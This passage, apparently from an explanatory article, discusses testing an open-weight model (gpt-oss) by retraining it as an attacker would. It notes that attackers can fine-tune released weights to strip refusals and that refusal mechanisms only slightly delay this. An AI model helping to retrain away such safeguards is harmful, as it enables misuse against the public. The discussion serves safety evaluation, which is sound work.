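However, the test is reliable only if the retraining is done well. If OpenAI's researchers had done it badly, gpt-oss would have looked safer than it was. A developer has advantages over an attacker, including more computing power and better knowledge of the model, but attackers can keep working on a released model for years with methods that didn't exist at the time of the test.

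The answer also depends on how capable the model is. It was reassuring for gpt-oss because even its strongest version was less capable than o3. Russinovich describes newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as approaching the strongest proprietary systems, so their developers can't count on a similar gap in capability. If a retrained copy is too dangerous, a refusal mechanism that adds a few hundred steps to the retraining won't make it safe. The developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or keep the weights private.
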